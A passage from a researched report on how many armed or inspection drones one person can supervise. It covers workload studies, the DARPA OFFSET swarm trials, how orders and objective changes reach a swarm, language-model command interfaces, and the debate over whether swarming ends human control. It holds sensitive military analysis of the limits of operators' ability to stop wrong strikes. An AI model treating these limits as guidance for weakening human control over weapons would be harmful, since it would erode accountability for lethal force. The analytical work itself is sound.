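| Workload on a ten-point scale | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

With the larger fleets, the pilots still had a fair idea of how the inspection was going, but they knew much less about which drones were in trouble and why. Anyone who has to stop a particular drone needs that knowledge.

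Total output rose with fleet size, from about 200 inspection points with 5 drones to 380 with 10 and 480 with 15, based on the averages per drone. But with 15 drones, pilots relied more on the software and mostly reacted to problems as they arose. One licensed pilot was comfortable with five, thought ten would be pushing it, and said, "15 I only do in a simulator."

Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound for reliable drones and consider 5 to 10 a more practical range. Applying the 70 percent threshold to their timings gives about seven, which falls within that range, but a study of six pilots and three fleet sizes can't establish a precise limit. They tested a planned inspection in which nobody was trying to deceive or destroy the drones, and did not test military missions or emergencies.

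### Why the formula fits a swarm less well

These calculations work best when every machine has its own task and needs its own help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), a paper by engineers at the defence company Northrop Grumman, explains that the operator's effort then grows in proportion to the number of machines. If the operator has to coordinate the machines, effort can grow faster. The paper gives the example of two robots pushing the corners of a box, where the operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight.

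In a swarm, the machines coordinate themselves, and the operator can send one order to all of them. An order that takes 60 seconds to prepare for ten drones takes about as long for a hundred. This helps explain how one person could command more than 100 robots in field trials, far more than in the experiments with independent machines.

Researchers can still use the formula if they count swarms instead of drones. The neglect time is then how long the whole swarm can go without help, which can hide what an individual drone is doing. A swarm of fifty drones may be searching a valley well while one of them heads for an ambulance. Because the swarm's overall performance is still acceptable, its neglect time has not run out, and under the formula the operator does not yet need to check on it.

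Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, measured this trade-off as part of a series of three experiments. One person had to command machines in groups to handle large numbers of them, but this reduced the operator's ability to observe and direct individual machines. Puscas says an operator needs to be able to do both, among other things, to control a weapon.

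The number of drones can also change during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked them to name the colour of the one that disappeared. They were less accurate after the number had jumped by eight or more than when it had stayed the same. They also tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than after no change, so losing two drones may not immediately reduce an operator's workload. In practice, software could do much of this spotting, and Hunt and colleagues expect operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling unfamiliar problems.

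The number of robots one operator can supervise, called fan-out, depends on the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves, so no single number applies to all swarms. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early search experiment in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. In the paper's own tests with large swarms of simple robots, some tasks showed no such plateau.

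### What "acceptable performance" leaves out

Every quantity in the formula depends on what researchers accept as good enough, and Olsen and Goodrich leave that choice open. For an assault, they suggest counting targets destroyed and losses taken. If nobody checks what the targets were, a drone that destroys an ambulance it mistook for a military truck could count as a success.

In *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (2025), by Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, players send robots to find keys and open locks, and any activity by a robot counts as acceptable. This measure is convenient for a game, but it would also count a drone flying towards the wrong target as performing acceptably and not needing the operator's attention.

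If researchers required a sound judgement about every target, the fan-out would be much lower. Suppose that each drone in the example finds a possible target every 300 seconds, and that checking it takes 120 seconds. The basic formula gives 300/120 + 1, or 3.5, so the operator can supervise three drones instead of 11, even before counting the time drones spend waiting for the operator. Some checks would take longer, such as working out whether the people beside a vehicle are soldiers. Quicker decisions always raise the fan-out in the formula, but Crandall and Cummings point out that shorter interactions are not always more efficient, and a hurried decision to attack may be a worse one.

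The formula also works best for machines that can wait. An inspection drone can hover until its operator is free, though it loses some time. A drone that has locked onto a target from 2,000 metres away may hit it in little more than a minute, unless its designers have programmed it to break off when nobody responds. If two such drones need a decision in the same minute, the operator may be able to stop only one of them, even if the average workload is low.

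## What trials of people supervising swarms measured

The trials in which one person commanded more than 100 robots were part of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman led the two main teams, which both brought their swarms to the final exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the people who commanded the Raytheon team's swarm. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size, and their evidence is mainly about how hard the commanders had to work.

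### The exercise at Fort Campbell

The exercise took place in a mock town about 300 metres across, with about 45 buildings. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a biological weapon there, and the swarm had to search the town, find the most important targets and secure them. Printed codes similar to QR codes represented enemies, civilians, bombs and pieces of intelligence. When a robot's camera read a code, software looked up its meaning and the robot responded. In the simulated fighting, robots and enemies disabled each other through Bluetooth signals.

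Two commanders, who had both helped to develop the system, took turns. They worked indoors, out of sight of the robots, in a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with a symbol for each robot. They had no live video. The team had tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the picture quality was poor, the network could carry few pictures and robots often lost contact.

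The commander chose from a menu of prepared behaviours, called tactics, such as surveying a building or returning to the launch area. Software could pick suitable robots nearby, or the commander could name them one by one. Before each session the team combined tactics into a mission plan, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. Shane Clark, who led the project at Raytheon BBN, says in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals".

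The figure of 100 includes simulated robots. On the main test days the team had 81 to 93 physical robots, and it added simulated ones that the commander handled in the same way. On the day official visitors watched, the commander sent out 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 only after 30 simulated robots had joined. Simulated robots also made less work, because they never got stuck, while physical ones often blocked each other's way. Taranta and colleagues report that one operator on the Northrop Grumman team had 174 robots in use at once, all of them physical.

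### How the researchers estimated workload

The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table recorded noise. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening workload. It added a value for visual workload and combined the five into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

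Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range. At five seconds each, that is about half an hour out of 17 hours. But the commanders crossed the threshold in eight of the 12 sessions, and the overload came in clusters. During the first 35 minutes of the visitors' day, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload. The longest unbroken stretch, on another day, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, which is several times as long as a drone needs to complete its attack after locking onto a target.

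The commanders rated their own workload at an average of 33 on a scale adjusted to 100, while the estimate from sensor data was 47. The sensor estimate may have been somewhat too high. Stress raises the heart rate, so the software sometimes reported heavy physical work when the commander was barely moving.

In another respect the estimates could easily be too low. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Watching the display was a large part of the commander's job, but the score could not rise when there was too much to look at. The noise meter also failed in every session, so the researchers replaced most of its readings with typical values. The 3 percent is a rough estimate for two experts on their own system, and a newly trained soldier might well do worse.

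### What overloaded the commanders

The number of robots did not predict overload well. The session with the highest share of overload, 9.5 percent, had only 26 robots, all simulated. The four-minute stretch of overload came when the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated robots while the network kept failing.

Problems with individual robots caused much of the trouble. On the visitors' day, the mission plan launched a large part of the swarm at once, and many robots blocked each other. The commander would normally have given them time to clear the jam themselves, but with an audience watching, began writing new orders to clear it. The highest workload score of the exercise came a few minutes later, as the commander tried to work out which robots were still stuck and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been disabled by the enemy.

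One commander described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots and had to pick them by hand for every order. In one session, this commander had to pick simulated drones out of a launch area that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew nearby. The other commander never felt overloaded enough to perform worse.

Network faults also left the commanders without a reliable picture. At one point the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," one commander said. That delay would matter little in a survey of rooftops, but in a strike, a drone shown on its way to a target could already have hit it.

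The closest thing to an emergency abort happened on 17 November, in gusts of about 45 km/h. Drones of one older type began to fall almost as soon as the commander launched the mission. Colleagues asked for a recall, but the display was not receiving data from the robots, and the commander could not give new orders until someone fixed the connection. The commander began recalling the drones about six minutes after the launch, and the delay was due to the broken connection rather than a slow operator. Nobody had planned this as a test of stopping a swarm, and one incident is weak evidence of typical delays.

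Despite these problems, Adams and colleagues conclude that the commanders completed their missions, though the definition of success varied. On the visitors' day, the goal was to launch every working robot and keep as many as possible moving, which a commander can do without checking what each robot has found. Adams told IoT World Today (*Study Finds Single Operator Can Control 100+ Drones; Revolutionizing Disaster Response*) that the work was a first step towards getting more data, not a final solution.

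### The people behind the single commander

The "single human" was the only person giving orders to the swarm, but other people helped run it. In the Raytheon team, a colleague decided which plans and tactics to use and told the commander, for example, to survey a particular building. Someone else looked after the software that passed orders to the robots. Others watched for safety hazards, changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled drones.

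Taranta and colleagues describe the division of work in the Northrop Grumman team more fully. It developed over several exercises, partly according to how much one person could handle without being overloaded:

- The *swarm commander* set objectives, made the plan and changed it as the mission went on, but did not give orders to the robots.
- The *swarm operator* turned the plan into tactics on the screen and reported what the swarm had found.
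- The *swarm health engineer* monitored the network and the robots, and fixed faults remotely.
- The *field operations officer* organised launches, recovery, repairs and safety.
- Eight or nine *field support* staff placed, collected and maintained the robots.

The Raytheon team's "swarm commander" worked the controls, while the Northrop Grumman team's told the operator what to do. Counting a network specialist who helped out, the Northrop Grumman team had 13 or 14 people for 174 robots, or about one person for every 12 or 13 robots. Better batteries and more reliable robots would eliminate some of these jobs. The commander and operator might still need to be different people, since the work was split to keep either of them from having too much to think about.

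Helpers can also add to the workload. Both Raytheon commanders said that talking to colleagues made the job harder, especially when a colleague switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new orders. In the last session the two commanders shared the swarm, each with half of the team's area. One felt that this lowered the workload, but the other felt that it raised it, because they had to tell each other their plans and work out whose orders had caused what they saw near the boundary.

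The Northrop Grumman operator could start a mission over most of the town with just nine tactics. But the robots could not find their position or sense their surroundings precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly carried out the first phase, reconnaissance. The figure of 174 is good evidence that one person can send out a large swarm to search an area. It is much weaker evidence that one person can command an assault, which would require more decisions, and more serious ones.

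### Keeping track of individual drones

At Fort Campbell, the headset displayed a running count of the available robots. Hunt and colleagues tested how well people keep track without such help, using the clips in which one of 4 to 24 simulated drones disappears. They ran two online experiments. The number of drones changed by at most two from one clip to the next in the first experiment, which had 16 participants, and by up to 16 in the second, which had 18. After each clip, participants named the colour of the missing drone and rated their workload.

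Small changes made little difference to accuracy, but people did worse after increases of eight or more and slightly better after equally large decreases.

After the swarm lost two drones, participants tended to rate their workload as equal to or higher than when the swarm had stayed at that smaller size throughout, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. This effect disappeared after a change of eight or more drones. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change forces people to start afresh. Participants described some of the sudden increases as stressful, and one said that a drop in numbers felt like "a bit of a relief".

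The differences were modest, and watching a seven-second clip is very different from supervising a mission. If the differences hold for real operators, the arrival of reinforcements could be riskier than the loss of a few drones, because people are most likely to miss something then.

The six pilots in the FleetScape inspection study had more time and a better display, but they still lost track of individual drones. Xu and colleagues asked them questions such as why particular drones had stopped, and their score fell from 0.88 with five drones to 0.56 with ten. Their score for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with 15.

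The pilots intervened more often with five drones than with 15, for example by rerouting them to improve the inspection. They could steer only one drone at a time, so in the largest fleet, taking over one left the other 14 to the software. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones by building so they could monitor and command each group as a whole.

Larger groups may also affect an operator's sense of time. In *From One to Many*, Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024) tested people with a swarm of 15 robots and found that time seemed to pass faster when several robots were active than when only one was. More active robots also made the task feel harder. An operator who has to judge how many seconds remain to call off a strike would need a clock on the display.

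The main studies differ so much that their numbers of machines are hard to compare:

| Study | Task | Machines | People at the controls | Main result | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Search a mock town and disable enemies | Up to about 100, some simulated | 2 developers of the system | Overload in 3% of estimates | Printed codes |
| Taranta and colleagues | Mostly reconnaissance in the same town | 174 | 1 expert operator | One person could deploy the whole swarm | Printed codes |
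| Xu and colleagues | Inspect simulated buildings | 5, 10 or 15 | 6 drone pilots | Awareness of the drones' status fell from 0.86 to 0.61 | None |
| Hunt and colleagues | Spot the loss of a drone in a short clip | 4 to 24 | 34 online participants | Accuracy fell after large increases | None |

People controlled the most machines in trials where they gave orders to groups, which is consistent with the fan-out calculations. When people have to attend to each machine, they can manage far fewer. *Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins* cites an earlier search-and-rescue simulation in which people did better with eight robots than with four or 12.

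### Whether operators catch a wrong target

None of the four studies in the table measured how often people notice that a machine has chosen the wrong target. The printed codes at Fort Campbell made identification easy, since a correctly read code has only one meaning. A machine would have to recognize an ambulance under camouflage netting without such a code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could raise the commander's workload, and they expect that even a few live video feeds would raise it.

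In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) had one person check what several drones found in a simulated search and rescue. They cite tests in which image-recognition software mistook rocks and branches for people and missed real victims, and they saw similar mistakes in their own simulation. So when a drone detects a person with high confidence, it stops and waits for the operator to confirm. When confidence is lower, it looks more closely and sends a temporary alert, then dismisses the sighting and moves on unless confidence rises or the operator responds.

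In a preliminary trial, operators felt pressured by the many alerts from the drones and often missed important advice from a second program on what to do next. Barr and colleagues then put both kinds of message in one list, coloured differently. In later tests, operators who received the program's advice performed significantly better than those who didn't. The arrangement works only if the drones can wait. The software also selects which sightings trigger an alert, so an operator who checks every alert carefully can still miss a victim.

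Other experiments come close to testing whether people can stop a mistake. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people, mostly students, guided a simulated swarm on a tablet and tapped the squares that the robots should avoid. They could prevent a bad move this way, but messages told them where the hazards were, and only the robots were at risk. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) also studied simulated swarms and found, in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, that people's performance depended on perceiving the situation and projecting what would happen next. An operator would also have to do both to stop a wrong strike in time.

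*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) deals with target identification directly, but without a swarm. Participants from the US Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answers. The researchers looked for people who gave up their own identification because the AI disagreed, in rounds where a printed guide would have settled the question. They left for future work whether people overlook what the system fails to report, and whether they override the system when they can. A supervisor with a veto over a swarm would have to notice such omissions and override the system when necessary.

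*UAV-SwarmAgent* (October 2026) describes a system that turns one typed sentence into search routes for up to five drones. Adding drones requires no extra typing. The operator only has to check the routes before launch and the pictures afterwards, and a mission sometimes produces dozens of pictures. In six simulated missions, a drone flew over the incident it was looking for but the software did not report it, so the operator would have had no picture to check. No people took part in the tests, so they did not measure whether operators catch such errors, or at what workload. The paper lists this as the first question for a user study.

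## How orders reach a swarm and how its objective is changed

When an operator types a one-sentence order for five drones, software has to turn it into five routes. Every order to a swarm needs a similar conversion because nobody steers the individual machines. The order also has to reach all of them, and they have to divide the new work among themselves. A pilot can redirect a single drone with a control stick, which avoids most of these steps.

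### Command, architecture and coordination

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe human control of a swarm in three layers. *Command* covers the orders people give. The *control architecture* determines which machines receive an order and how it becomes a set of tasks. *Coordination* is how the machines carry out those tasks together. During a mission, people act mainly through command, since engineers have settled the other two layers in advance.

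A supervisor might command twelve drones to search a valley. In one architecture, a single drone receives the command and assigns each of the others a strip to search. In another, all twelve receive it and agree among themselves who searches which strip. The drones then coordinate, for instance by sending one another updates, to avoid covering the same ground twice.

The orders a person can give a swarm depend on what engineers have prepared. In 2020, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, a swarm could follow an order to go to an area, look for red things and form a boundary around them, but only if a programmer had defined "red thing" and "boundary". No swarm could follow an order like "take that hill". Operators could also pick a behaviour from a library stored on each machine, or set limits in space and time. When the US Air Force began testing 103 tiny drones called Perdix, its planners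 asked for a flight plan for each one. None existed, because the drones' software worked out the paths during the flight. The planners had to get used to specifying a box of airspace instead.

### Who assigns the tasks: four models

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) sets out four models for organising a swarm, from the most to the least centralised. The models also differ in how precisely the operator can direct an order.

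| Model | How the machines get their tasks | Whom the operator can address |
|---|---|---|
| Central | One planner collects information from all the machines and gives each its task | One machine, a subgroup or the whole, through the planner |
| Hierarchical | Squad leaders direct the machines in their squads, and higher-level controllers direct the leaders | Most easily a subgroup, through its leader |
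| By consensus | The machines exchange messages and settle the division of work by a vote or an auction | Usually the whole |
| Emergent | Each machine reacts to what its neighbours do, as birds in a flock do | The whole, or a few machines that influence the rest |

The right-hand column describes what each model makes easy, but designers can add other ways to give orders. *TACOS* (Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera, 2025) presents an interface that lets one pilot use ordinary language to direct a single drone, coordinate a group or hand a task to the whole fleet. Designers can also mix the models so that, for example, a swarm shares data by consensus but follows a leader along its route. Scharre suggests that the best swarm would switch models as conditions change, using a good data link while it lasts and local decisions when it fails.

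Central control lets the operator direct the machines most precisely. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (2026), Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich of the German Aerospace Center compare ways to control swarms on missions in which failure could cost lives. They rate central control high for predictability and human involvement, and decentralised control low for both. They consider it "virtually impossible" for a person to make each decision in a decentralised swarm, though an operator can still set constraints beforehand or review results afterwards. Hybrids, which plan the mission centrally and leave details to the machines, cope better with failures but are rated only medium for predictability and low for human involvement. These ratings summarise trends in other researchers' studies and are not measurements.

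Researchers differ on which kind of swarm takes up a new objective faster. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich favour central control, because a planner can send out a new plan, whereas a decentralised swarm may need new rules on every machine. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect a shorter delay when an operator broadcasts to the whole swarm, since no leader has to pass the order on. They could both be right, because a broadcast should be quick if the machines already have a search behaviour and the order only changes the area, but someone has to change the rules on every machine if the new objective requires them to interact differently.

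### Following one order from area A to area B

Suppose twelve drones are searching area A for artillery when a report comes in that families are sheltering there. The operator wants the drones to leave area A and search area B.

The operator first has to learn that something has changed. A pilot with one drone might see the families on camera. An operator with twelve drones is less likely to see them and may depend on a radio message or a colleague. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), counts such outside information among the main reasons to have a human operator. The person who hears the news may not be the one at the controls. In the team that Taranta and colleagues describe, for example, the commander and the operator are different people.

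Next, the operator has to state the new aim in a form that the swarm can use. Kolling and colleagues distinguish four ways to do so:

- choose another prepared behaviour
- change a setting, such as the distance between machines
- place virtual markers that attract machines, repel them or trigger a behaviour nearby
- steer one or more leaders that influence the others

For area B, the operator would probably keep the search behaviour and draw a new boundary. Choosing from prepared behaviours seems to suit beginners. In one experiment in the survey, untrained operators did better choosing this way than using virtual beacons, although both methods offered the same behaviours.

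A library also limits what the operator can ask for. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a network of European think tanks, objects that such playbooks reflect the designers' intentions rather than the operators'. If the library has a behaviour for searching an area but none for watching it from a distance, the operator has to use the closest available one, whereas a pilot flying a single drone can improvise any manoeuvre the drone can perform.

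Software then translates the order and can change its meaning. "Leave area A" could mean leave at once or leave after each drone has finished its strip. The order also doesn't specify what a drone should do if it has already found a vehicle there and is following it. A pilot settles such questions by controlling the aircraft directly. In a swarm, the software applies one interpretation to all twelve drones, so a single misreading can affect the whole mission.

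The translated order still has to reach every machine. Kolling and colleagues conclude that swarms tend to have less bandwidth and longer delays than other robot systems. They describe a swarm of 112 robots in which one gateway robot received new software and broadcast it to the rest. They also describe underwater gliders that can receive orders only when they surface. Gliders that surface at different times will start on a new objective at different times.

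Even over a fairly reliable link, some drones in a large group are likely to miss an order. If each drone has a 95 percent chance of receiving it, and the chances are independent, the probability that all twelve drones in a group receive it is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54 percent. For fifty drones it is 8 percent. Repeating the message helps against random losses, but less against a jammer that covers part of the area, because the drones there will miss it again. A pilot with one drone has a 95 percent chance of reaching it and can usually tell at once whether the order arrived.

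The drones that received the order then have to divide area B. A central planner can calculate the new division, while a consensus swarm has to hold another vote or auction. In the meantime, unlike a single drone, the swarm has both the old objective and the new one, with some drones on their way to area B and others still searching area A. Drones that react to their neighbours can complicate this further. Kolling and colleagues warn that when an operator splits a swarm, the parts may go on interacting and interfering with each other. A drone that missed the order might drift along with the others without the new objective, or hold some of them back.

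Finally, the operator has to check that every drone has complied, and a display designed for the whole group can hide those that have not. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues review, operators searching for targets did about as well when they saw only the centre and spread of a swarm as when they saw every robot. Such a summary is much less suitable for finding a straggler. Suppose the two areas are 6 km apart, eleven drones are close together in area B and one is still in area A. The centre of the swarm is then 500 metres from the eleven, and the spread (the standard deviation) is about 1.7 km, which could just as well describe a swarm searching a wide area. In a larger swarm, a single straggler affects these figures even less. With 49 of fifty drones in area B, they fall to 120 and 840 metres.

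Some robots can be left behind when a swarm moves. *Fluidic Body* (2026) studied people moving a group of small robots as if it were an extension of the hand. The standard controller brought most of the group to its goal about as quickly as the new one but left a few robots stuck behind obstacles.

Delays make checking harder. Kolling and colleagues report that a display that predicted the swarm's movements helped operators cope with a slow link. But if the prediction assumes that every drone received the order, it will wrongly show the straggler in area B. Each drone could correct this by reporting its position and current task, though Verbruggen points out that real-time updates from every member of a large swarm take a lot of bandwidth. An operator with one drone gets the same confirmation from its camera.

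If the families are in danger, an operator might prefer to stop the drones first and give them a new task later. The same obstacles apply to orders to stop, and there is usually less time to overcome them (see the next section).

### When a new order comes too soon

Resending or correcting an order while drones are still scattered between the two areas can make matters worse, though an operator who sees them will be tempted to do so. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) explains that a swarm needs time to stabilise after an instruction before it is ready for another. Researchers call the benefit of leaving it alone during that time *neglect benevolence*.

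Leaving a swarm alone sometimes improves its performance, because the machines have time to finish adjusting to one another. Neglect time in the fan-out formula is based on the opposite assumption, that leaving a machine alone never improves its performance. Kolling and colleagues give the example of a flock that is told to change direction several times in quick succession. Some members have turned and others have not, so the gaps between them grow, and the flock can break into pieces that no longer coordinate. In a simple target search, operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm adjust between commands.

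Another experiment in the survey tested whether people can find the right moment. The participants watched a swarm move from random positions towards one formation, and had to choose when to order it into a second formation so that it got there as early as possible. If the operator gives the order after *t* seconds and the swarm then needs *S*(*t*) seconds to form up, the total is

*T*(*t*) = *t* + *S*(*t*)

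An operator with one obedient machine should normally give an order immediately. With a swarm, waiting can shorten the time needed to carry out the order by more than the length of the wait. For example, if a swarm takes 90 seconds to get into formation when ordered immediately, but only 50 seconds when ordered 20 seconds later, waiting gets it into formation 20 seconds sooner. Researchers have proved that such cases exist for linear time-invariant systems, a simple class in which the response is proportional to the input and the rules stay the same over time. With practice, participants learned to give the order close to the best moment. That moment was hard to identify from the swarm's movements alone, and a display that drew on the control algorithm seemed to help.

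Verbruggen calls this way of operating highly counterintuitive and concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that require constant control or time-critical decisions, which would include many military tasks. This conclusion goes beyond what the experiments tested. They measured how soon a simulated swarm reached a formation or how well it searched, and waiting did no harm in those tasks. But in area A, the drones may keep looking for a target during those 20 seconds. An operator who wants them to leave has good reason to give the order at once, even if the swarm then takes longer to settle in area B.

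The finding is more useful for orders after the first, when the operator needs to know whether the drones are still adjusting or have failed to comply. Waiting is right if they are adjusting but harmful if they have not complied. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests estimating how far a swarm has settled from the time since the last instruction, how well the machines are keeping together and how accurately they are heading in the ordered direction. A display could show this estimate, but none of these measures would identify a single drone that never received the order.

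### Orders in ordinary language

Armed forces hope that operators will soon state objectives by talking or typing. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced a competition worth up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into orders for a mixed fleet. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group ran the competition jointly with DIU and the Navy, wanted commanders to describe effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

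ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. The department reported progress on 19 November 2026 but will publish the results only when the competition ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

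People quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) said OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not run the swarm or choose targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation.

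Translating an order into code can change the mission. *UAV-SwarmAgent* plans drone search routes from one typed sentence. In an early version, a language model wrote the code that sent out the drones, and one model rescaled the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. The developers then used a fixed program for this step instead. A model used only to translate orders for armed drones could make the same kind of mistake and send them to the wrong place.

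*SkySim* (2026) describes a simulator in which a user can type "Form a triangle around the center" for three drones. A language model receives the drones' current positions and must reply with three sets of coordinates, all at least half a metre above the ground. A program then checks the format of the reply. This check can detect a reply that isn't a proper list, but it can't detect that a triangle is in the wrong place.

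Results on harder tasks are mixed. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had six language models run simulated swarms from take-off to the end of the mission without human intervention. The missions included covering an area, flying in formation and irrigating fields. Without planning tools and automatic checks, the models were unreliable even on simple tasks. The tools and checks helped substantially, though extra planning knowledge did not improve every model. The researchers also note that identical inputs can lead to different swarm behaviour, so an order that worked in training may not produce the same result in the field.

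Their models are now well behind the best. In a comparison in *UAV-SwarmAgent*, the three newer models completed the planning in all 135 missions, using fixed tools for the routes. Across all 255 missions, the system found the simulated incident in 244. In five of the 11 failures, the model had not planned a stop near the incident. An operator checking those routes before launch could have found them sensible.

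De Cubber and Doroftei (2026), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, propose a stricter design in *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*. Belgian Defence helped fund the project. Their software would accept only task types that engineers have defined, such as observing or patrolling, and would avoid filling in anything the operator left unsaid. It could display its interpretation and would summarise the planned actions so that the operator could confirm or correct them before the drones moved. It would divide the work by simple rules, such as splitting a search area into parts, rather than rely on emergent behaviour.

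If the operator ordered the swarm to leave area A, such a display might show that two drones would finish their strips first, and the operator could object. De Cubber and Doroftei acknowledge that a more expressive language makes the system less predictable. They present a concept and report no tests with operators. Reading the summary also takes time, which matters little when the drones are changing search areas but more when one of them is about to strike.

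Software can also keep pursuing an objective after the commander has changed it. NODA AI, an American company that announced a $100 million Pentagon contract for this kind of software in August 2026, says that missions continue in line with the commander's intent even when communications degrade (NODA AI, 2026). This is valuable as long as the intent stays the same. If the commander changes it while some drones are out of contact, those drones can only follow the intent they last received.

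### Why the rules for one machine do not predict the group

Even a correct order that reaches every drone may not produce the behaviour the operator expects. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for predicting how a group will behave from the rules its members follow.

A well-known model of animal groups shows why. Each animal moves away from very close neighbours, lines up with those a little further off and moves towards those further still. Kolling and colleagues report that these rules, none of which specifies a group pattern, can produce a loose swarm, a rotating ring or two kinds of parallel movement, depending on the sizes of the three distance zones and where the animals start. By analogy, a swarm that loses two drones or starts from different positions might do something its operator has never seen, even though every machine is following its rules.

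This makes testing much harder. Engineers can check that each drone follows its rules, but according to Verbruggen they can't validate the swarm from the programming of its members. Mathematical models of the whole swarm also often fail in practice, because messages arrive at different times, no machine has complete information, and programmers build in some randomness so that the machines don't all do the same thing at once.

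A swarm cannot be tested in every situation. Even if each drone could only be searching, travelling or returning, twelve drones would have 3 to the power of 12, or 531,441, possible combinations, without counting differences in their positions, the weather or the enemy. For fifty drones the number has 24 digits. Errors are also difficult to recreate, and Verbruggen notes that most tests take place in simulations or laboratories, without the disturbances that cause much of the unpredictability. Someone testing a single drone still has to deal with weather and jamming, but not with the reactions of 11 other drones.

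Testing is still worth doing. Researchers have proved that certain simple swarms will gather at one point if the machines know where their neighbours are and there are no obstacles. Verbruggen calls verification "not fundamentally impossible" and thinks research may eventually solve the problem. Designers can make verification easier by using fewer behaviours and by having software assign the work explicitly, as De Cubber and Doroftei propose.

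People can learn to anticipate a swarm to some extent. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues review, participants had to predict whether a swarm would cover more of an area by spreading out or by first gathering in one place. They chose correctly about 60 percent of the time at first and 80 percent after 50 rounds, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. An operator who picks the wrong behaviour one time in five can still manage a search by trying again, but that error rate would be alarming in an attack.

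The benefits that armed forces want from swarms come with some unpredictability. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, argues that a robot swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their adaptability. Military thinkers have responded with looser, less direct forms of command, meant to govern neither too much nor too little. The argument applies best to swarms that rely on emergent coordination. It is weaker for a dozen drones with a central planner, which are less adaptable but also more predictable to their operator.

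### Does swarming end human control?

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that machines which coordinate among themselves are out of human control in some circumstances, but call this "not an inevitable consequence" of the technology. In one of their examples, a person chooses the target and authorises the attack, and the swarm selects the drone to carry it out according to distance and payload. The operator still makes the most important decision and delegates one that may have little moral weight.

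Verbruggen doubts that control works this well in practice. An operator can't command "the swarm" itself, because only the individual machines exist, and many control methods influence the group indirectly. Operators often misjudge a swarm's state, so they can't foresee what a command will do. Verbruggen also cites researchers who think some swarms might be difficult to control at all once they are operating.

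Both sides qualify their positions, which brings them closer together. Verbruggen says that the most serious problems concern decentralised swarms, especially emergent ones, and that not every problem applies to every swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concede that no single architecture is at once predictable, fast, resilient and easy to influence. They show that designers can preserve human control, but Verbruggen gives reasons to expect that designers often won't. Both works rely on other people's research, and neither includes a test of what happens when someone changes an armed swarm's objective.

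Verbruggen's worry is more pressing in war, because the central designs that give an operator the most influence depend on good communications, which an enemy will try to jam. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to choose decentralised swarms, which keep working without a planner but are harder to redirect.

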